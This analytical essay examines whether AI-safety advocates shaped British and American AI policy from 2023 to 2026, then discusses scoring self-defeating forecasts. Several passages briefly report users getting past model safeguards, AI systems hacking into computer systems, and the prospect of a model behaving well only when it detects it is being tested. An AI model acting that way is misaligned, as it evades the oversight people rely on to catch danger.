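Dunn relied heavily on former officials, many of them unnamed and recalling events three years later, and some had reason to make themselves sound far-sighted. But if the account is roughly right, the first people to alarm the British government were mostly the heads of AI companies and a famous scientist, and a political adviser made the introductions. None of them was telling ministers that governments would fail to act.

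The table sorts the advisers and recruits by their earlier ties to groups concerned with AI catastrophe. Several details come from The Citizens, a non-profit journalism group whose findings appeared in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

| Person | Part in the British response | Earlier ties to AI risk groups |
|---|---|---|
| Henry de Zoete | Adviser in Downing Street from 2022; now directs the institute | None reported. Worked on the Vote Leave campaign, and with Altman in Silicon Valley |
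| Matt Clifford | Advised on the taskforce from April; represented Sunak for the summit | None reported. Co-founded a start-up investor that two of DeepMind's founders had backed |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the taskforce from June, then of the institute | Not on the staff of any such group, but signed the pause letter and invested in AI safety companies |
| Jade Leung | The institute's chief technology officer, later its vice-chair | Led OpenAI's governance team, after working at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford |
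| Yoshua Bengio | Advised the taskforce; chaired the scientific report | Signed both public warnings. His institute in Montreal had an Open Philanthropy grant |
| Paul Christiano | Advised the taskforce | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. His research centre was a partner for the summit |
| David Krueger | Researcher on the taskforce | Mentor for 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service; about $2.3 million from the movement's funders |

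The people with the closest ties mostly arrived late. De Zoete and Clifford were advising before the taskforce turned towards safety, but Christiano and Krueger joined after Sunak had set it up. They can't have caused him to create it, though they could influence which dangers it studied. Similarly, RAND helped with the contents of an order in Washington that other people had already decided to issue.

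Hogarth is harder to classify. A technology investor with stakes in more than 50 AI companies, he published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 about the race to build what he called God-like AI. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) described the essay as viral and noted that he had warned of "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Sunak's office appointed him two months later. He worked unpaid and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. No published source reports that the essay got him the job, but it would have recommended him to officials who wanted a safety taskforce and put off those who wanted only a growth fund.

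### The charge of capture

Critics thought the wrong people had taken over the agenda. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) put it most crudely: "The weirdos have captured Westminster." It blamed money from Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, for making fringe beliefs respectable. Byline Times raised concerns about both effective altruists and AI companies, which it said had much to gain if governments overlooked the harm AI was already doing. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argued that fears about existential risk had often overshadowed many existing harms and drawn attention away from enforcing existing law.

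The officials gave a more ordinary explanation. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, reportedly at a cost of about $60 million, and that he expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models they released in 2024. Nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months. He thought competition would make such a delay much harder next time, and that private companies knew too little about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them properly. Mian added that companies shouldn't be "marking their own homework", and that a new science of testing deserved public money.

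Both men denied that they had ignored present harms. At one summit session, researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when it had cues that the person asking was working class. Mian said that journalists had "massively oversold" the split between people worried about present risks and those worried about extinction. But Clifford acknowledged that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk.

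The critics' case is fair about what the summit discussed but much weaker about what the government did. Hogarth's essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, reposted by Today in the Markets, sketches a regime in which only researchers in one highly secure facility could try to build such a system, and all other attempts would be illegal. Sunak hired Hogarth but adopted nothing like this regime. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, their response to the white paper consultation, ministers still praised their "agile, sector-based approach". Effective altruists did not get a single law from the British government, which counts against the claim that they had captured it.

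Once it began work, the taskforce also focused less on apocalyptic risks than its critics had feared. Hogarth told TIME that it would put near-term risks first, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or design pathogens. These risks could still be catastrophic, but officials could easily worry about them without ever having heard of effective altruism.

### What the companies wanted, and what Britain wanted

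The companies influenced the terms of government access. After the June speech, officials asked the three laboratories for their models' weights. The laboratories regarded the weights as their most valuable property and refused. Officials then realised that they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have asked for the weights. TIME reported that they would rather keep the companies friendly than risk losing access altogether. Officials also worried that company staff might watch the tests. As a compromise, the laboratories agreed not to log the tests on their servers, and the government's testers agreed not to put classified information into the models.

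It is less clear that the companies wanted the emphasis on safety. An AI executive's warning can be sincere and still help the business, since it makes the product sound powerful and gives the executive access to ministers. But the industry was divided. One former official recalled Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, protesting that the government was "putting people off AI".

Hassabis's later visit to the cabinet suggests that the effect of a warning depends a good deal on what the listener already needs. In November 2024 he spoke to the ministers of Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, who had spent two months learning how little money they had. According to Dunn, Hassabis presented AI as a solution to the government's problems, promising growth and a more productive state. He hadn't necessarily changed his mind, because someone can believe that AI might cure diseases and might also kill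 everyone. But Starmer's ministers wanted a way out of their budget problems, and they were enthusiastic when he offered one.

Sunak needed a role for Britain, which had left the European Union and had no part in the AI rules that EU lawmakers were negotiating. Britain also had no leading AI models under national control, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Dunn argues that this left Sunak with little choice but to bring other countries together. In his June speech, Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and he pitched the idea to Biden, with limited success according to Sanchez-Graells. Growth was one of Sunak's five stated priorities, and he introduced his safety plans as part of making Britain the best country in the world for technology companies.

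These ambitions help to explain why Sunak chose a summit and a research institute. Both raised Britain's standing, and neither put off investors, as a strict law might have done. The Institute for Government noted that he was active abroad but regulated lightly at home, and suggested that this could reduce Britain's influence if America and the EU wrote stricter rules together. But ambition doesn't explain why he chose safety. He could have sought prestige with a summit on AI and medicine, or AI and growth. Safety was attractive because famous scientists and company heads were saying that the danger was serious, and no other government had yet taken the lead on it.

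### The forecaster who took the job

ChatGPT probably mattered most. Hardly anyone in government would have made time for AI in the prime minister's schedule without it, and it comes first in nearly every official explanation. But ChatGPT alone could explain the April version of the taskforce, in which Britain would spend its £100 million on infrastructure and better public services. The warnings of danger best explain the version Sunak described in June. Private warnings from the companies had arrived first, and the public ones gave him an argument he could repeat in speeches.

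The record contains almost no forecasts that governments would neglect AI risk. Sunak quoted the pioneers on how dangerous AI might be, but not on how badly governments would handle it. Neither Clifford nor Mian mentioned wanting to prove anybody wrong.

The one exception is Hogarth. Near the end of *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth (2023) predicted that the race would continue and that it would probably take a catastrophe "to wake up the public and governments". No catastrophe came, and by June he was running a government taskforce on AI safety. The prediction probably did not defeat itself, even though he joined the government's response. Ministers had announced the taskforce before he published the essay, and they more likely chose him for his expertise and his alarm than for one sentence about governments. He had also asked for "significant regulation" in the essay,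 and by that standard the government that hired him had only partly responded.

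## Would governments have acted without the advocates?

Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that people who had expected governments to neglect AI risk had been wrong. He cited the year's events, including the order, the Bletchley summit, a congressional hearing, the pause letter and the extinction statement. These happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. Because they came so soon after a run of impressive language models, he thought the models had prompted most of the response, "rather than any special push from EAs" (effective altruists).

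His advice to advocates depended on this claim. If governments regulate frightening new technologies by default, advocates can stop campaigning for rules and concentrate on making the rules good. But if governments acted because advocates pushed them, stopping the campaign would be a mistake.

But two of the events on his list, the pause letter and the extinction statement, are poor evidence of what happens when nobody campaigns, because advocates organised both.

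### Did the policies "just happen"?

One reader on LessWrong replied that the policies "did not 'just happen'" and that people worried about AI safety had put a huge amount of effort into them. This reader drew the opposite lesson to Barnett, that trying to govern AI might work and advocates should do more of it. Another reader thought most of the year's successes would not have happened without those people. Neither reader named a decision that the effort had changed.

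Ulrik Horn, commenting on the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that governments were acting partly because effective altruists had funded work on AI. He cited a ranking of think tanks on AI that placed the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute above Chatham House, a century-old British institute for international affairs. SiebeRozendal looked up how the ranking was made and advised against relying on it. Its compilers had surveyed thousands of think tanks, journalists, donors and policymakers, but several fairly unknown institutes also ranked near the top. Horn agreed that he had not checked it carefully.

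SiebeRozendal agreed with Horn's conclusion but gave a better reason for it. He said effective altruists had spent years making the arguments credible and working out which problems to focus on, and he reminded Horn of CSET, the Georgetown centre. So when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became worried, they could read up on the arguments and speak openly. A commenter on *Heramb Podar's quick takes* similarly suggested that in Britain, years of replies to official calls for evidence had helped make existential risk a normal subject. That would help explain why officials had already mentioned it in their March 2023 white paper.

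Other readers agreed with Barnett. One, using the name JWS, attributed the pessimists' mistake partly to a libertarian distrust of government in the San Francisco area and partly to a belief that AI would improve too suddenly for politics to matter. Barnett answered that he shared much of that distrust but had expected regulation anyway, because governments usually respond to a scary technology, even if they do it badly. SammyDMartin thought governments did nothing in 2021 because officials hadn't seen what was obvious to people who followed AI closely, and that the pessimists mistook this for an inability to act.

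The disagreement has continued. A commenter on a later post, *The AI people have been right a lot*, called it "unclear and worth being skeptical of" whether the AI safety community had affected government interest at all. The question is hard to settle partly because some of the work is secret. The OpenAI employee who had thought the pessimists too gloomy also said that people working quietly in Washington can't talk about their part in things like executive orders, so outsiders undervalue it. That is probably true, but the secrecy would also make it hard to tell if someone had contributed nothing.

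The disagreement is also partly about who counts as an advocate. Barnett denied that effective altruists had made the difference, but the advocates included many people outside that movement. In Britain, the people who first alarmed Downing Street were mostly heads of AI companies. Barnett could therefore be right about effective altruists in Britain even if Sunak would have done very little without warnings from someone.

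One reader told Barnett that a bet on future regulation wouldn't settle their dispute, because the advocates would still be at work. Barnett thought it fairly pointless to forecast a world without them, since they would almost certainly intervene. That is sensible planning advice, but it leaves his causal claim untested. The four tests used for Y2K and the ozone layer can at least narrow the range of plausible answers.

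### Before and after ChatGPT

Barnett's argument is about timing, and the timing supports it fairly well. Between 2019 and 2022, while Open Philanthropy was building up its network in Washington, the American government increased support for AI research, restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and published the nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The government did not require any developer to report whether a model might be dangerous.

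OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within eight months, the British government had turned a growth fund into a safety taskforce and seven American companies had made commitments to the White House. Biden's executive order on AI followed eleven months after the release. The advocates' network was larger in 2023 than in 2021, but it did not grow suddenly enough to explain this jump in government action.

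Public opinion moved at about the same time. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. By August 2023 the share was 52%. The pause letter, Yudkowsky's TIME article and the extinction statement all appeared between the last two surveys, so the increase is weaker evidence for Barnett than it seems. The figures don't show how much of the rise came from using chatbots and how much from hearing famous scientists talk about extinction.

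The new language models also partly prompted the warnings themselves. The OpenAI employee suggested a rule of thumb that the more seriously people take the prospect of AGI, the more seriously they take AI risk. Hinton and Bengio fit it well, since both became much more worried once they thought AGI might be close. Without the new models, these two scientists, the most influential of those who gave warnings in 2023, might not have spoken out.

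The earlier work may still have mattered. The models could have given governments a reason to act, while the advocates supplied arguments, staff and proposals that would otherwise have taken years to produce. Timing can show that the network wasn't enough by itself, but finding out what ChatGPT would have caused by itself requires looking at governments that the advocates hardly reached.

### Rules made without them

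The LessWrong reader who sided with Barnett proposed China as a useful test, because worries about AI catastrophe had less influence there. China was already regulating AI before ChatGPT's release. Rules that took effect in March 2022 let users switch off personalised feeds and made companies register any recommendation algorithm that could sway public opinion. The deepfake rules that regulators drafted in January 2022 took effect a year later and required labels on synthetic images, video and speech.

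Chinese regulators reacted to ChatGPT faster than the US government did. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, they published draft rules for generative AI, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Companies offering chatbots to the public had to use lawful training data, respect "core socialist values" and, if their services might influence public opinion, pass a security assessment. A draft technical standard published that October described how to test a model's answers for forbidden content.

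The same reader thought American work on testing might have influenced the Chinese rules, but thought it more likely that testing is just the common-sense way for a government to stop AI from misbehaving. This weakens some of the apparent evidence of the advocates' influence elsewhere. They recommended that governments test AI models, but a government that had never heard of them could easily think of it too.

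China is an imperfect comparison. A Chinese standards institute wrote in 2018 that AI which might threaten human life needed regulation and assessment, and a national standards committee raised the concern in a 2019 paper that algorithms might improve themselves, so Chinese officials had encountered the idea of dangerous AI. Their government also controls online speech closely and can issue rules without much debate, so its speed is a poor guide to what an American president would have done.

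The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, well before most people took AI catastrophe seriously. The proposal regulated AI according to its use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and setting safety requirements for others, such as screening job applicants. It had no special rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those later, and the final Act, agreed in December 2023, treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a possible "systemic risk". The threshold in Biden's order was ten times higher. By then the Future of Life Institute and others had lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose models, so only the 2021 proposal is a fair test of what Europeans did with little help from the advocates.

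The table puts timing and place together.

| Case | Had ChatGPT appeared? | Influence of advocates | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, 2021 | No | Little | Proposed binding rules on particular uses of AI |
| China, 2022 | No | Little | Binding rules on recommendation algorithms, draft rules on deepfakes |
| United States, 2019–2022 | No | Growing | Chip export limits and voluntary guidance |
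| China, 2023 | Yes | Little | Binding rules on chatbots within nine months, mostly about content |
| United States and Britain, 2023 | Yes | Considerable | Reports on dangerous models, a safety institute and a summit on catastrophic risk |

Five cases can't prove much, and they differ in many other ways. But governments regulated AI with or without the advocates, and they moved faster after ChatGPT. The last row differs from the others in which risks governments addressed. China regulated AI as a threat to public order, and the European Commission regulated it as a product that could injure people or violate their rights. Governments made loss of control over AI, or AI's help in building weapons, a main subject of their response only where the advocates had influence.

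This distinction helps to settle part of the argument in the comments under Barnett's essay. The reader who proposed the China test also thought that key parts of Biden's order reflected the advocates' concerns, and that without the advocates the order would have looked more like the Blueprint. The text of the order supports that guess. The forecast that governments would ignore AI was wrong in Beijing and Brussels for reasons that had little to do with the advocates. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a forecast that governments would ignore catastrophic risk, because neither the Chinese rules nor the 2021 proposal did much to address it.

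### When the advocates lost access

Another of Barnett's readers, Harrison Durland, agreed that people who had expected governments to do nothing useful should change their minds a little. But he asked how often such political talk leads to real action. He feared that officials would delay the measures, weaken them or aim them at lesser dangers, "only for the government to move on to the next crisis."

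The next fourteen months went much as he had feared. The number of organisations that reported lobbying the federal government on AI rose from roughly 160 in 2022 to roughly 650 in 2024. California legislators passed SB 1047, the AI bill that mattered most to the advocates, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had co-sponsored. It would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe, and it used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom was willing to regulate AI in other ways, and noted when he announced the veto that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, on matters such as deepfakes.

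President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting duties in September 2024 but never finished it, so they ended with the order. In *Have we already lost*, an AI safety writer recalled deciding on election night that AI governance was now "playing on hard mode", and found that the new administration had opposed or revoked many of the developments they had counted as progress. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

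This collapse is only weak evidence that the American response had depended on the people who promoted it, although the persistence test points that way. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, and his party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal this one. He would probably have revoked any Biden order on AI, even if effective altruists had never met with White House officials. Executive orders are easy to revoke when the other party wins, wherever their contents came from.

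Other parts of the response lasted. In November 2023, the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test new models before and after release. Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but they kept it. A month later, in their plan for AI, they directed it to evaluate advanced models for risks to national security.

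The British institute fared better. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That moved it further from what the critics of 2023 had wanted. The institute no longer depended on having a prime minister who was alarmed about AI, since Starmer's government kept the staff and most of the work despite being much keener on growth than on existential risk.

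### Mythos and the return to Washington

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, including those of banks, governments and hospitals. By early May, reporters had learned that the White House was planning its own AI oversight. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) accused the administration of calling things "stupid and worth ripping apart" and then hurriedly rebuilding them in a worse form.

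On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). ChinaTechNews's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) attributed the order to concern about Mythos and called it an about-face by an administration that had wanted to leave AI companies alone.

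The same month, after users had reportedly got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign access to both. Anthropic had to take the models offline altogether for more than two weeks. Biden's order had given officials no power to delay or interrupt a release. In July, after complaints about these curbs, the White House was reportedly considering a new regulator for AI safety (PYMNTS, *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models*, 2026).

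Officials worked out the details of the testing scheme over the summer, mostly in private. They met AI executives on 4 August, and the next day *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the planned exemption. Many other details stayed confidential, as *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) noted that week. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported some time later that it was still secret.

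On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

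The accord set no dates, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of that month, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

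On 6 December, Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit took years.

### Who or what brought it back?

The events of 2026 are useful evidence on this question because they repeated part of what happened in 2023 under a government that had rejected the advocates. Visible capabilities may prompt governments to act regardless of who advises them, or people and institutions left over from 2023 may have made a quick response possible.

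Considerable evidence supports the first explanation. Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Vance had deliberately avoided discussing safety. Yet Trump signed an order on testing advanced models about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. Biden, whose advisers were much more sympathetic to safety concerns, had signed his order in 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Mythos also threatened things that any government would want to protect, such as banks, and officials could worry about that without having read anything about AGI.

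The speed might seem to favour the second explanation instead, since Washington had done some of the preparation in 2023 and 2024. The Commerce Department already had a centre for testing models, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it access to models before release, and officials had three more years of experience with AI than Biden's staff had started with. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. People inside government were worried enough about the centre's independence to talk to reporters, but the request also suggests that the White House valued its staff.

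But in the summer of 2026 the government didn't look much like it was following a prepared plan. Officials forced two models offline, dealt with the complaints, considered setting up a regulator and then completed a framework they wouldn't publish. If the centre had been ready to handle a model like Mythos, the White House would have had less reason in July to consider creating another body. The order also came quickly partly because it required so little. Biden's staff had drafted mandatory reporting rules and assigned tasks to many departments, while the main provision of Trump's order was an invitation to companies.

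The signs of the advocates' influence on the accord are ambiguous. Its outside auditors are closer to the independent assessors Jeff Alstott recommended in 2023 than anything in Biden's order was. But Alstott also wanted unsafe models held back, and the companies in the accord did not promise to do that. Audits and board committees are also standard in finance, so the White House could have borrowed them from there.

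According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the December statement said the companies had agreed to controls that would "monitor the alignment of models" and keep them from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. "Alignment", meaning whether an AI's goals match what people want, is a term from the small field that the pessimists helped to found. A White House hostile to AI safety now uses it for one of its main worries. The term may have reached the White House through the companies, since every big AI company was using it by 2026. Anthropic had also disclosed several incidents of hacking by its AI, which gave officials a concrete reason to worry about this particular danger. The advocates' influence would be easiest to look for in the August testing framework, but outsiders can't read it.

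The first explanation has one more complication. Anyone could try ChatGPT, but the public learned what Mythos could do because Anthropic had tested it, decided that releasing it was too dangerous and said so. Another company might have released the model, leaving hackers to show what it could do. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they worried about safety, and Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in their company. *Have we already lost* complains that the AI safety community now barely exists independently of Anthropic. The advocates had lost their access to the White House by 2026, but people who shared their fears were building the most alarming model and could decide how the government heard about it.

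Visible AI capabilities still explain more of the government action in 2026 than institutions do. The order of 2 June would probably not have been issued without Mythos or something like it, but it could plausibly have been issued without the Commerce Department's centre. The centre probably saved the government some months in working out how to test models. People who shared the advocates' fears may have had more influence through what Anthropic chose to disclose than through anything they had built in Washington.

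### Whether, when and in what form

Governments would almost certainly have regulated AI without the advocates, as Barnett argued. China and the European Commission had started work on AI rules before ChatGPT was released, Governor Newsom of California signed 17 AI bills in a month, and much of Biden's executive order on AI dealt with discrimination, jobs and fraud.

Governments would probably have acted on catastrophic risk without the advocates too, once a model had made the danger obvious. Mythos made the danger of cyberattacks obvious, and the Trump administration responded. A model that was good at designing pathogens would presumably get a similar reaction. It is much less clear that governments would respond to a danger they couldn't see, such as an AI that behaved well in tests because it detected that it was being tested. The British institute was already planning to test for deception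 in November 2023, as SammyDMartin noticed at the time, although nobody had yet caught an AI deceiving its makers in a way that mattered. The advocates and their allies are the most likely reason it planned those tests.

The advocates had a modest effect on timing in the United States. The US government asked developers for safety information in October 2023, and without the advocates it might have waited until Mythos, a little over two and a half years later. That delay is an upper limit, because the companies had already volunteered for security testing in July 2023 and a frightening model could easily have prompted officials to act sooner. Some of the time gained was also wasted, since Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. The head start has been more valuable in Britain, where the institute has worked without a break since 2023. Its staff have spent three years learning how to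 test models, and people who started in an emergency couldn't easily replace them.

The advocates' greatest influence was on the form of the response. Governments don't habitually come up with a threshold based on computing power, questions about models that copy themselves, or a public laboratory that looks for dangerous abilities. Left to themselves, the Chinese wrote rules about speech and the Europeans wrote rules about products. The Trump administration treated AI as a national security matter, with a secret testing framework and a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. Its scheme may prove stronger than Biden's, but so far the companies have agreed to hire their own auditors and can withdraw at any time.

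## How should a forecast be scored when it may have changed the outcome?

Suppose someone had announced in 2020 that there was a 90% chance that governments would neglect AI risk. The usual measure for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If governments then responded, the forecaster would score 0.9², or 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by saying 50%.

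The Brier score is fair to weather forecasters because their forecasts don't change the weather. It is less obviously fair to someone whose forecast may have helped prevent the event it predicted.

### Forecasts that stay true after people hear them

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them and so make them wrong. Two papers from 1954 showed that a public forecast can still be accurate when people react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani considered a price forecast that changes what suppliers expect and therefore the price. Herbert Simon considered an election poll that changes how people vote. All three looked for a fixed point, which is a forecast that matches the outcome after people have reacted to it.

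A graph shows why a fixed point usually exists. The announced probability runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting probability runs up the side, so accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. However people react, the curve showing the resulting probability starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends this argument to many numbers at once.

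The theorem proves that an accurate forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know how the whole market works, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. An essayist writing about AI in 2017 could hardly have known which officials would read him, let alone how many would believe him. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) is more pessimistic, finding that even well-behaved model economies may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

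There may also be no accurate forecast to give when the response to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine policymakers who impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. If they impose it, there are few cases; otherwise there are many, so every possible forecast is wrong. Government decisions can look like this, since a president either signs an order or doesn't. But a forecaster rarely knows exactly which forecast would persuade the president to sign, and given that uncertainty, the probability of a signature rises gradually with the forecast chance of neglect. So the pessimists could probably have announced a chance of neglect that was still accurate after they announced it, if any of them could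 have worked it out.

### A worked example

Suppose that after a forecaster announces a probability *p* of neglect, the actual chance of neglect is 0.9 − 0.6*p*. The more alarming the forecast, the harder people work to prevent neglect. Announcing 0% has the same effect as silence and leaves the chance at 90%. These numbers are invented, and the real effect of the pessimists' forecasts was probably far smaller.

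| Announced chance of neglect | Resulting chance of neglect | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0.900 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 54.5% | 57.3% | 0.2455 |
| 56.25% | 56.25% | 0.2461 |
| 90% | 36% | 0.522 |
| 100% | 30% | 0.700 |

A forecaster who announces 90% lowers the chance of neglect to 0.9 − 0.54, or 36%. If neglect happens, he scores 0.1², or 0.01, and if it doesn't, he scores 0.81. Weighting these by 36% and 64% gives about 0.52, roughly twice as bad as the score for announcing 50%. Yet he was exactly right about the chance of neglect if he had kept quiet, and his forecast cut that chance by more than half. Someone who announces 100% reduces the chance of neglect even further and gets an even worse score.

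An announced forecast *p* is accurate if it equals the true chance after the announcement, 0.9 − 0.6*p*. This happens when *p* is 0.9 ÷ 1.6, or 56.25%. But the expected score, where lower is better, is 2.2*p*² − 2.4*p* + 0.9, which is lowest when *p* is about 54.5%. The true chance is then about 57.3%, so the best-scoring forecast is slightly too low.

The reason is that an expected Brier score has two parts. If *q* is the true chance, the score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first part penalises inaccuracy. The second depends on how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when *q* is 50%. Normally a forecaster can't affect the second part. Here, announcing slightly less than the accurate figure makes neglect slightly more likely and therefore easier to predict. The inaccuracy adds about 0.0007 to his expected score, but the greater predictability subtracts about 0.0014. A commenter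 on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explained the general result in the same way, and suggested that this effect might be why people are overconfident, since confidence can bring success.

### Why a better score can mean a worse forecast

Computer scientists now study this problem as "performative prediction", a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two goals that a forecaster might aim for. A performatively stable prediction is the best one for the outcomes it produces, so the forecaster has no reason to revise it afterwards. A performatively optimal prediction has the lowest expected error when its effect on the outcome is included. In the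 worked example, 56.25% is stable and 54.5% is optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues also found that repeatedly updating a prediction to match the latest results eventually produces a stable prediction under certain conditions, including a weak enough reaction to the prediction. The forecaster in the example could announce 90%, observe a rate of 36%, announce that, observe 68.4%, and continue through 49% and 60.6%, approaching 56.25%. A bank can do this because it has thousands of borrowers, but someone forecasting how governments would respond to ChatGPT's release could not, because it was released only once.

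Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reached a more encouraging result, though it also relies on repeated observations. He proved that a learning algorithm can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however the predictions affect the outcomes. But he also showed that such predictions can match the outcomes perfectly while explaining none of the variation in them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still describes the field's aim as finding models that work well in the conditions they create.

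A scoring rule is "proper" if an honest forecaster expects the best score by reporting what he believes. The Brier score is proper as long as forecasts don't affect events. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that when forecasts do affect events, every strictly proper rule fails in some cases, even when there is exactly one accurate forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate.

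They also showed that, for a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance is at most the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the worked example, the limit is 0.6 × 0.045, or 2.7 percentage points. This equals the gap between 54.5% and 57.3% before rounding, and is small enough that it hardly matters.

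Self-fulfilling forecasts can cause much worse problems. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.255 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the announced probability. The accurate forecast is 51%, but a forecaster who announces 100% gets a slightly better (lower) expected score, 0.245 against 0.250, and raises the real chance to 75.5%. He therefore has an incentive to make the run more likely. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found that proper rules can reward this sort of manipulation, and designed a simple class of rules that avoids it in his model.

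Oesterheld and colleagues also found a partial remedy for yes-or-no questions. Some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as anyone likes, but they give forecasters a very strong incentive to be honest at some probabilities and almost none at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that degree of accuracy. A government's response to AI has at least four possible outcomes (absent, late, weak or adequate), so a better scoring rule won't solve the problem.

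The pessimists weren't trying to score well as forecasters, but the bigger difficulty in judging them is deciding what to compare their forecasts with.

### Conditional forecasts and the world nobody sees

In the worked example, the forecast "90% if nobody warns" is correct, but once the forecaster publishes a warning, nobody can observe the world the forecast describes. Boeken and colleagues would call this forecast counterfactually correct. They call a forecast observationally correct if it matches the outcome in situations that can actually arise. They suggest that the Covid-19 forecaster announce two numbers, one for a world with social distancing and one for a world without. Both can be true at once, and both remain true when officials react.

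The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends the same approach for AI. It suggests that experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe partly because some assume strict regulation and others assume none, without saying so. Conditional forecasts would make those assumptions explicit. A commenter replied that self-affecting forecasts aren't really paradoxical, because there is usually a fixed point (a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it), but agreed that people underrate conditional forecasts.

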